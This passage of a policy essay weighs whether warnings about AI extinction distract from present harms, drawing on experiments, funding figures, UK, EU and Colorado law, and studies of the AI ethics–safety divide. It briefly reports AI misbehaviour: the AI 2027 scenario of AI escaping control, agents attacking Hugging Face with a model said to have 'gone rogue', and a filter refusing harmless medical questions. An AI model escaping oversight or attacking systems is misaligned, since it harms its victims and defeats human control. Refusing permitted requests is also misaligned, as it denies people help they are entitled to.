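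The institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, so this finding gives no reason to trust the more accurate forecasters more on the larger question. Predicting test scores well is apparently a different skill from judging the danger, or at least nobody has shown that they are the same.

In a separate study, the institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity about epidemics that people cause accidentally or deliberately. Their median estimate was a 0.3 per cent chance each year of one that killed more than 100,000 people. They thought this would rise to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected that to happen after 2030, but when the institute's partners tested a model in 2025, it had already reached that level. The test consisted of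 written questions, which are easier than laboratory work, so the result doesn't mean that the risk had already risen fivefold. The specialists were wrong by years about the date, but they could still say what they would fear and which safeguards would help. A safeguard set to begin when AI reached that level would have started on time despite their mistake, while one scheduled for 2030 would have started too late.

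*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, made the opposite error. It described month by month how AI might automate its own development and escape control. The team later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. For instance, they had expected a score of 85 per cent on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best model scored about 75 per cent that summer. Most of their less quantitative predictions were on track. They deserve credit for making testable predictions and checking them, but they graded their own work, and one year of results is weak evidence about the scenario's later and much more dramatic events.

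All these checks concern what AI systems can do, because test scores are easy to compare with a prediction. Laws mostly concern what happens to people, which is harder to predict.

### What useful early work has in common

Foresight helps most when it describes specifically how a system could harm a person or institution. A regulator can't act on "AI could be misused", but can act on "this model can find flaws in hospital software", which specifies what to test, who could be harmed and what to fix. The people who would be harmed should help write these descriptions, since they are the most likely to notice when forecasters have misunderstood how the harm would happen.

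If a measure's present benefits are enough to justify it, it can go ahead before strong evidence exists, even if forecasts are poor. Otherwise, early action is justified only if the possible harm is grave and hard to reverse, and there is some evidence that acting early would prevent more of it than acting later. Publishing the weights of a frontier model is hard to reverse, so it is a candidate for early rules. A rule that applies only to models shown to be able to help make weapons would keep most of the benefits of open publication, provided that the developer tests each model before publishing it and someone else checks the result.

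The agency in charge of an early rule should also say in advance which findings would lead it to tighten or relax the rule, because a rule that can only get stricter will stay in place even if the forecast behind it proves wrong.

Even a precise and timely warning is useless if nobody has to respond to it. *Challenger*'s engineers understood the seals, knew which temperatures were dangerous and proposed a simple remedy, but their managers could overrule them. Many governments also did little with repeated warnings of a pandemic before COVID-19. A dangerous-capability evaluation has the same weakness if the company that receives the result is free to release the model anyway. A law could make the evaluation more useful by requiring the company to postpone release until an outside body has reviewed the result, with a deadline so that the review can't become an indefinite ban.

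## Does attention to future risks take attention, money and law away from present harms?

Even well-aimed work on future risks can leave people worse off today if it uses up attention, money or legislative time needed to address present harms. Kate Crawford made this distraction claim in 2016, and it has come back with each new wave of warnings about human extinction.

### Four claims under one name

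In June 2023, four weeks after scientists and executives published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that the journal seemed to make the absurd assumption that nobody can worry about two things at once.

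The claim that future risks distract from present harms returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, an employee of Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, an engineer at the company, then put the chance of that happening within a decade at 10 per cent or more. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepted that both men were sincere but thought the dangers that urgently need laws are fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, breaches of copyright and political deepfakes. He cited the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who has argued that talk of extinction may obscure such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it to.

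Ethan Mollick made a milder version of the argument when Mills interviewed him in November. He agreed that people should worry about an apocalypse, but said "1,000 other things" worried him and were already going to happen. His main example was jobs. He wants a policy that encourages companies to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and he fears that a panic about extinction will make it impossible to discuss anything else.

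Price and Connelly are right that one person can hold both concerns. But the distraction claim is about how people and institutions use limited time and money, and it combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others. Warnings about the future might reduce public concern about present harms, media coverage of them, the money and researchers devoted to them, or the laws and public bodies that deal with them. The test of each claim is whether present harms would have received more attention, money or legal action if fewer people had warned about the future.

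### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the most direct test of public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance so they could not choose them to fit the results.

Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with the opening lines of the stories, and a control group read nothing. The first group read about AI as a threat to human existence, the second about present harms such as bias, and the third about the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

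In February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of present harms. The figure in brackets is the P value, adjusted for the 69 hypotheses. It measures how easily chance could produce such a difference, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

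| Rating of present harms | Study 1, US | Study 2, US and UK | Study 3, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven changes are increases, and only the one in Study 1 is significant. The seventh, in Study 2, is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, the direction the distraction claim predicts. It was clearly significant before the adjustment and missed the usual threshold by 0.001 afterwards. The fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger but recruited no Britons, so it would have missed an effect that occurred only in Britain.

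The headlines did change opinions about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3 on the five-point scale. Because people had taken in the message, the lack of a consistent fall in concern about present harms is more informative. In Study 3, people also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms. Their conclusion is fair, though their paper's title is more definite than the Study 2 result supports.

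Headline experiments cannot test much of what critics fear. Participants read for a few minutes, while the public has heard warnings of extinction for years. A newspaper story about extinction takes space that another story could have filled, but in the experiments it replaced nothing. Participants could also give both kinds of risk high scores, because the rating scales did not make them choose. Editors, donors and legislators may react to such warnings differently from members of an online survey panel.

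In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn which messages about AI would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

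The test used only three messages per theme, a small sample, and one unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health. It also measured which messages persuade people, not whether one concern displaces another. Still, the results suggest that concern about extinction would not easily displace the public's concern about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger of extinction seriously and want the public to demand protection from it, yet they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children. They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after the 2023 statement on extinction and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

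Since then, concern about extinction has grown among some Americans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned about it rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that Americans were still concerned that AI may take jobs. Neither poll followed the same people over time, so they cannot show whether one worry grew at the expense of the other.

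People can be concerned about something when a pollster mentions it and otherwise hardly think about it. About half a per cent of Americans name AI or computer technology when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. A politician who follows such rankings has little reason to act on either present AI harms or future AI risks. If warnings of extinction raised that figure, the extra attention could come from subjects unrelated to AI.

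### Media coverage

Critics have a stronger case about the media. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists accuse technology leaders of monopolising the global discussion of AI, and reporters of helping them by inviting their predictions. Some safety researchers have conceded part of this. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, complained that articles about advanced AI were mostly alarmist and had led researchers to dismiss a caricature of the problem. She wrote that she would be very happy if the media stopped writing about superintelligence and covered the safety and ethics of existing systems instead.

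The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a documented harm to a company, and it made a modest number of headlines. Coxon's prediction that September made far more. The difference was plain to people who followed both stories, but the comparison is rough, and a count of articles would be better evidence.

Coxon's warning is unlikely to explain the modest coverage of the attack, because most of that coverage came weeks before he resigned. Newspapers report hacks every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, while extinction would affect every reader and takes no technical knowledge to imagine. The warning also brought the attack more publicity. According to Ball, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI incident when CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction.

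Existing grievances about AI may also have helped his warning spread. Fortune (2026) compares it with Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 and the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI a year later. At the time of those earlier warnings, the public had hardly begun to object to AI, and data centres were not yet the political issue they had become by 2026. If Fortune is right, anger about what AI companies were already doing increased attention to a future risk, which is the reverse of the distraction claim.

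Google searches also show no sign that the earlier wave of warnings displaced attention to present harms. Searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and most of the leading organisations that work on present harms rose after the spring of 2023. In a simple regression on search data from January 2022 onwards, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3, and interest in copyright fell by the same amount. For most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The regression is weak evidence for either side because it assumes that no hidden factor moved both kinds of search, which is doubtful when so much AI news arrives at once.

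Ball's most interesting complaint is that many reports said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", as if it were a criminal acting alone. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI's inadequate security instead. A newspaper can therefore cover a present harm at length and still draw readers' attention away from the people who could have prevented it. Counting articles or surveying how worried people are would not detect this kind of distraction.

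Extinction stories could also draw coverage away from less dramatic catastrophes. Safety researchers and some of their critics agree that society does far too little to prevent these. A 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 influenza pandemic, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations. This neglect began long before extinction from AI was a popular subject, so coverage of that subject cannot have caused it. Voters tend to reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preventing one, which also hinders spending on protection against large cyberattacks.

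### Money and talent

In 2018 Krakovna denied that immediate and longer-term efforts compete for funds, describing them as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Much of the money for work on advanced AI came from donors particularly interested in it, such as Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy, who were unlikely to pay for safety work that would not also apply to advanced systems. She also thought that researchers who care most about social justice would study bias anyway, and that the number who had left for longer-term work was negligible.

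Grants from two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, fit her description. In 2021 the foundations promised about $3.1 million to three organisations concerned with present harms: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute. In 2023, the year of the extinction statement, they promised the same three about $3.3 million. Ford made its two grants that August, when the warnings were already well known. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, though they set no timetable.

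These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slower loss. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, and three organisations are a small part of the field. Funding for present harms might also have grown faster without the warnings, or the warnings might have helped it grow by making AI a fashionable cause.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue the opposite on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions. They report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They blame longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live gives a figure that no present harm can match. In their view, this makes a real exchange between the two sides impossible,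 because one side's method is designed to override the other's concerns.

That describes how some donors reason, but it does not show that their money would otherwise have gone to present harms. A donor who ranks causes this way would probably have chosen pandemics or nuclear war next, well before biased hiring software. But if even a small share of the money would have gone to present harms, the loss could be important because the sums are so unequal. One per cent of $336 million is about $3.4 million, slightly more than Ford and MacArthur together promised the three organisations in 2023. So even if Krakovna is right that the two pools of money barely overlap, the overlap could matter a great deal to the smaller one.

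Her description of the safety field as very small is out of date. In the conference data that Silva and Oduro collected, safety papers had overtaken ethics papers by 2025. Some of the new safety researchers may have given up work on fairness, but others may have come from parts of computer science that had little to do with either field. Somebody would have to trace their careers to find out. Ethics research is more likely to lose students than established scholars, since a well-paid fellowship can decide what students work on before they specialise.

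Money can also buy influence. Loi and colleagues give the example of Max Katz, who was placed in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022 by an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy, including a series of forums with outside experts. The example shows that the future-risk side had access to an important office. It is harder to show that this took attention from present harms, because the nine forums included sessions on work, elections, privacy and copyright, and only one dealt mainly with doomsday scenarios.

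Government spending on future risks is more likely than private donations to take money from work on present harms, because one department often pays for both. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The same year it offered about £400,000 in its Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition to find ways to reduce bias. Without the alarm about advanced AI, the government would probably have spent the £100 million on something unrelated to AI, but a minister who wanted to deal with AI as a whole could have divided it differently between present harms and future risks.

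### A British institute drops bias

Warnings about future AI risks first reached heads of government in 2023, so if they crowd present harms out of law, the effect should have appeared then. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered dangerous models but also discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. When Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, he removed both kinds of protection.

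The British summit on AI safety, held days after Biden's order, fits the claim better. Three of its four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. The government gave almost the same explanation in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

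The announcement, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that its work would not change. Ten days later, in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. But the institute's stated remit had narrowed. According to The Independent, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, had promised in 2023 that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

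This seems to support the distraction claim, but the institute also took on more work on some present harms. It set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. It also continued to study the danger that models themselves might act against people's interests. The government had divided the institute's subjects by whether they concerned security, which included some present harms, such as fraud, and excluded others, such as discrimination.

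The government gave national security and economic growth as its reasons. It hoped that the institute would raise public confidence in AI and so encourage businesses to adopt it. It announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day. In a letter that UK Parliament (2025) published, Kyle also wrote that the change met "public expectations" of such a body. American politics may have contributed. Three days before the announcement, Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that his government opposed heavy regulation of AI and the use of AI for censorship. The evidence is circumstantial, but American influence would explain why the announcement mentioned bias and freedom of speech together.

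The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes specialists who objected that the government was turning from safety towards national security. Their objection is reasonable, but the competing priority they identified was national security, not the future risks named in the distraction claim. Britain created the institute because of concern about future AI, and without that concern there would probably have been no institute to study bias.

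Kyle said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check that the systems they use are reliable. That answer should be judged partly by the size of the Challenge. A public body can reasonably specialise if another body has the money and staff to do the work it leaves out.

### A European delay and a repeal in Colorado

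The European Union has also put the two kinds of rule on different timetables. Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Duties on high-risk uses, such as systems that decide who gets a job or a welfare payment, were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A company with a very large model must already assess the model's systemic risks, while a welfare office using a biased fraud detector has more than a year before the AI Act's main safeguards apply.

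When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late and that simpler rules would make European business more competitive. In July 2025 the heads of several dozen large companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause that would also cover the rules for general-purpose models. They obtained a delay, but not for those rules.

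Concern about future risk may have helped protect the duties on general-purpose models, but there are simpler explanations. Those duties were already in force when the Commission made its proposal, they affect few developers, and some of them concern present disputes, such as whether developers respect copyright. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also added the ban on sexual deepfakes, so lawmakers had not lost interest in present harms. They postponed the rules that would have imposed costs on the most businesses and public offices.

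In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States, aimed at discrimination in decisions about such things as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect, with a narrower law that starts in January 2027.

According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), Colorado no longer requires companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a programme to manage the risk, assess a system's effects every year or report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. Under the new law, a company must tell people when it uses an automated system in an important decision. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days, and they can ask to correct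 false personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a trained person reconsider the decision.

National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) argues that the state has moved to a more targeted model and has not abandoned regulation. That is true for someone who loses a job because of an error in their file, but less true for discrimination, which usually shows only when somebody compares many cases. No single patient could have discovered the bias in the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, however clearly the hospital explained the decision. The 2024 law would have required companies to look for such patterns. The new law also excludes scores and predictions from the right of correction, so that right would not cover an error like the hospital program's, which was in its scores.

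The record suggests that concern about future risks had little to do with the failure of Colorado's original AI law. Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement* reports that AI companies and the governor, Jared Polis, objected soon after the law passed that it went too far. Polis asked legislators to revisit it before he even signed it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Several attempts to amend it ended in deadlock. In autumn 2025 he convened a working group, and the legislature adopted most of its plan. Even the narrower replacement has met resistance. Both sides in a lawsuit agreed to a federal court order that temporarily bars the attorney general from starting to enforce it.

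The best argument from American law that future risks distract from present harms is the contrast between states. While Colorado was dismantling its rules on AI discrimination, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Much of this contrast can be explained by whom the laws regulate. The heavier duties in the three catastrophic-risk laws fall on a few large developers, many of which had already published safety frameworks. Colorado's original law had many more opponents because it applied to employers, banks, insurers, landlords and hospitals, as well as the companies that sell them software.

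A legislature that has passed a law against catastrophic AI risks might also feel that it has done enough about AI. That could be happening somewhere, but it can't have happened in Colorado, which has no frontier-model law. Its legislators were still paying attention to discrimination. They argued about the state's AI discrimination law for two years, and the businesses that would have had to comply with it got most of what they wanted.

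## Can people who disagree about the future of AI work on the same problems and policies?

Colorado's employers, banks and hospitals had little in common, but together they helped defeat a law they all disliked. People who want rules for AI could form a similar coalition, even if some fear biased hiring programs and others machines that escape control. In 2019, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* urged the two groups to read each other's work, but most of their papers still largely ignore the other field.

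### How often the two fields discuss each other

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers that had appeared by July 2025, 1,775 on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers are everything the two largest AI ethics conferences had published since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

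A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. A passing citation earns a 2, and a paper whose main subject is the relation between the fields earns a 4. The integration score measures how far a paper combines the two fields' concerns, from working entirely within one field to building a joint method or proposal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 and 4 as high, which gives four combinations of high and low scores. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain.

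| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Number | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score does not show that a researcher refused. Someone who studies how a robot copes with noisy sensors may have no reason to discuss hiring discrimination. Disengaged papers that briefly mention the other field make up 34 per cent of all safety papers and 21 per cent of all ethics papers. The 95.4 per cent figure shows that the two fields work separately, but it does not show hostility between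 them.

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. One example is the argument that fear of losing control of AI depends on AI having abilities that deployed systems often lack. This objection is substantive, so some of what the study classes as confrontation is useful criticism.

The scoring is less reliable than the exact percentages make it look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in the three rarer groups. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to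 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures partly measure how persuasive its reasons were.

The check also covered only 100 of the disengaged papers. If the model had overlooked a bridging paper in 2 per cent of all the disengaged papers, there would be about 67 more, roughly doubling the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work that calls itself "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is likely to include bridging papers. Papers that join the two fields are rare, but there may be many more than 59.

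### Shared problems and missing engineering

The same study finds that ethics and safety researchers work on many of the same problems without working together. Both groups want to explain a model's decisions. Ethics researchers often ask whether a rejected applicant gets an explanation she can act on, while safety researchers look inside the model for ways to monitor and control it. Both complain that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, do not measure what they are supposed to or have leaked into the training data. Both also think AI is poorly governed, though ethics researchers focus more on who is liable and safety researchers on whether systems stay reliable throughout their lives. Researchers in both fields also study how to learn people's values and build them into a system.

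The fields overlap most directly in value learning, though their researchers also disagree about it. Reward modelling, which trains a program to predict human preferences, is a topic in about 25 per cent of bridging papers and 38 per cent of confronting papers, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. A bridging paper might use the technique to examine whose values a chatbot should follow, while a confronting paper might dispute that contested values can be combined into one target.

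Engineering is almost absent from these exchanges. None of the 59 bridging or 32 confronting papers deals with adversarial robustness (keeping a system working when somebody tries to trick or tamper with it), although a fifth of the disengaged papers do. The gap matters because protections can interfere with each other. Some methods for making language models less toxic have biased them against marginalised groups, and there is a mathematical proof that a system is harder to train to be both robust and private than to be only one of these. People can therefore agree that two protections are desirable without knowing how a company could provide both.

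Coverage of public oversight is similarly uneven. It comes up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only one of the 21 from ethics, although ethics researchers have long worked on auditing. These numbers are small and come from coding by a second language model that nobody independently checked, so they are better used to suggest joint projects than as measurements.

One such project would be a shared benchmark. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* proposes testing both whether a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards and whether it treats different groups fairly. For example, a filter might block every question about making weapons but also refuse harmless medical questions written in a minority dialect. It would pass an ordinary safety test but fail the joint one.

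### Who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, also examines which researchers work together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword searches and a language model to reduce these to 6,442 papers on safety, ethics or both. They mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field.

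The fields are further apart than chance would produce, but not enormously so. Starting from a safety researcher and moving from co-author to co-author, you can reach 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers within five steps. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was 21.5 per cent.

They also warn that the two fields depend on a few people to connect them. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. With the random labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration arises because a few people in the network write with many others, rather than because of the divide between the fields.

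The study's data also contain signs of more mixing between the fields than the headline figure suggests. Just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. Shared keywords don't necessarily mean a shared research programme, but co-authorship figures can miss exchange between the fields, since people can learn from papers by researchers they have never worked with.

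Roytburg and Miller want conferences to create tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious about merging the communities, because separate groups can follow independent lines of inquiry that forcing them together would weaken. The communities can still take political action together without co-writing papers.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

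Stix and Maas propose that the two communities use an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons without resolving their disagreement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term to explain how judges who disagree about basic principles can still decide cases. Suppose three judges must rule on whether the police may attach a tracking device to a suspect's car without a warrant. One objects to the loss of privacy, another to the interference with the owner's property, and the third thinks an earlier case settles the matter. All three can rule against the search without agreeing on the reason.

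Governments with different religions and ideologies did something similar in 1948 with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They accepted a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

Such an agreement makes sense when a theoretical dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas think AI policy meets both conditions. Experts interpret the same failures of current systems in opposite ways, while governments are already choosing rules and institutions that will be hard to change. If the experts quarrel in public, officials may start to treat them as rival lobbies.

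The proposal does not require anyone to accept the other side's view of the future. Loi and colleagues, for example, reject the extreme positions for and against AI, but say that AlgorithmWatch takes short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously. An organisation with that view could support a rule on powerful models without endorsing any prediction about superintelligence.

Stix and Maas support their case with two historical examples. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences stayed united behind concrete goals, and their work helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a bitter public dispute in 2003 that left people with a caricature of the field. These examples show that unity can help, but Stix and Maas chose them to illustrate the point, and the arms-control example fits their proposal poorly.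 The scientists had developed a common understanding of how missile defences affected nuclear deterrence, so they agreed on the reason for the policy as well as the policy itself.

Stix and Maas suggest several places to start:

- norms for publishing research that somebody could misuse;
- international rules on military AI;
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation;
- limits on tools that let governments or companies watch people and steer their behaviour.

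The last of these shows how people can support the same limits for different reasons. Someone concerned with present harms may want to stop companies and officials from manipulating people now, while someone concerned with the far future may fear that a government will one day use the same tools to impose its values permanently.

These agreements are fragile, most obviously because the parties may agree on words instead of a policy. The statement "Developers should ensure responsible AI" commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named tests. Stix and Maas recognise this danger and recommend staying close to specific measures.

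Even a specific measure needs interpretation. If both communities won a law requiring independent audits of "high-risk AI", but the regulator had money for only 20 audits a year, it would have to choose between auditing welfare offices' fraud detectors and auditing frontier models. The law would not resolve this, because its supporters never agreed on what the audits were for. An official or a court would then decide the dispute they had postponed.

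An agreement can also fail because one side's goal changes. If a new model gave real help with weapons, safety researchers might want the audit reports kept secret, while ethics researchers might still want them published. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar tension over open models, between safety researchers' concern about misuse and ethics researchers' concern about power and access. Careful drafting can limit the damage from disputes over interpretation and changes of goal. For example, the law could reserve a share of the audits for each kind of system and set a date for renegotiation.

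A less visible drawback is that a quick compromise may end a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. Stix and Maas therefore regard incompletely theorized agreements as a stopgap, and they admit that their argument assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute.

### Distrust, and who defines safety

Some critics object to the people who warn about extinction as much as to the warning. When the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared in 2023, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called it "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or distort the EU's AI Act. A better estimate of the probability of extinction would not answer her objection, because lobbyists can use even a real danger to influence regulation.

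Some ethicists have therefore recommended discussing the size of a risk separately from the politics of raising it. They would assess size with a standard tool of corporate risk management, a grid that plots each risk by likelihood and impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company can prevent spills this year while preparing for a future in which its carbon-intensive business is no longer viable. Similarly, a sceptic could acknowledge that AI poses a risk of extinction and argue for tolerating that risk for now.

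The grid would make some disagreements more precise, but it would not make the discussion neutral, because someone has to choose which risks to include and whose losses count as large. For critics who think the other side has a hidden agenda, even filling in the grid together concedes too much. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Such critics could more easily accept an incompletely theorized agreement, since two groups can support the same clause without meeting or approving of each other.

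People also disagree about what "safety" means. In a 2023 *Science* article, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson asked on whose terms people were defining AI safety. Lazar summarises the article in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as an argument against a narrow technical approach and for considering AI as part of larger social systems. On this view, a model that does what its developer intends can still be unsafe if the developer uses it to gain power or profit at the expense of people's rights.

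Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, defends a narrower meaning of the term. He compares the broader one to requiring the American workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. The agency could not do all of this well, he argues, and its more political work would create opposition to the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for many years, told him that preventing extinction and making bank lending fair are different projects and need different names.

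Nelson answered that academic researchers and companies' safety teams had always used the word "safety" broadly, and that the British government had narrowed its meaning when setting up its institute. The American record partly supports her. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination and bias in its principle of safe and effective systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also favours a broad meaning and argues for judging efforts to prevent any harm from AI on their merits.

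A broad definition of safety does not satisfy everyone who works on present harms. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) was wary even of a speech by Vice-President Kamala Harris that counted threats to individuals and communities as safety risks, because it still built policy around "safe AI". His caution looks reasonable after Britain dropped bias from its institute's work in 2025. Bias had been included under the shared label, but the label did not guarantee that it would stay. For a coalition, the legal definition of the harm is therefore more important than the name of the institute.

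It also matters who helps write that definition. A November 2023 meeting at Stanford, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, notes in its account that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a great deal about the problems. Two groups of academics could reach a workable agreement without involving the people it would affect most.

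### Coalitions in California and Congress

California's SB 1047 attracted an unusual mixture of supporters in 2024. The bill would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to take precautions against catastrophes and to be able to shut the model down. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared that it would damage open and academic research.

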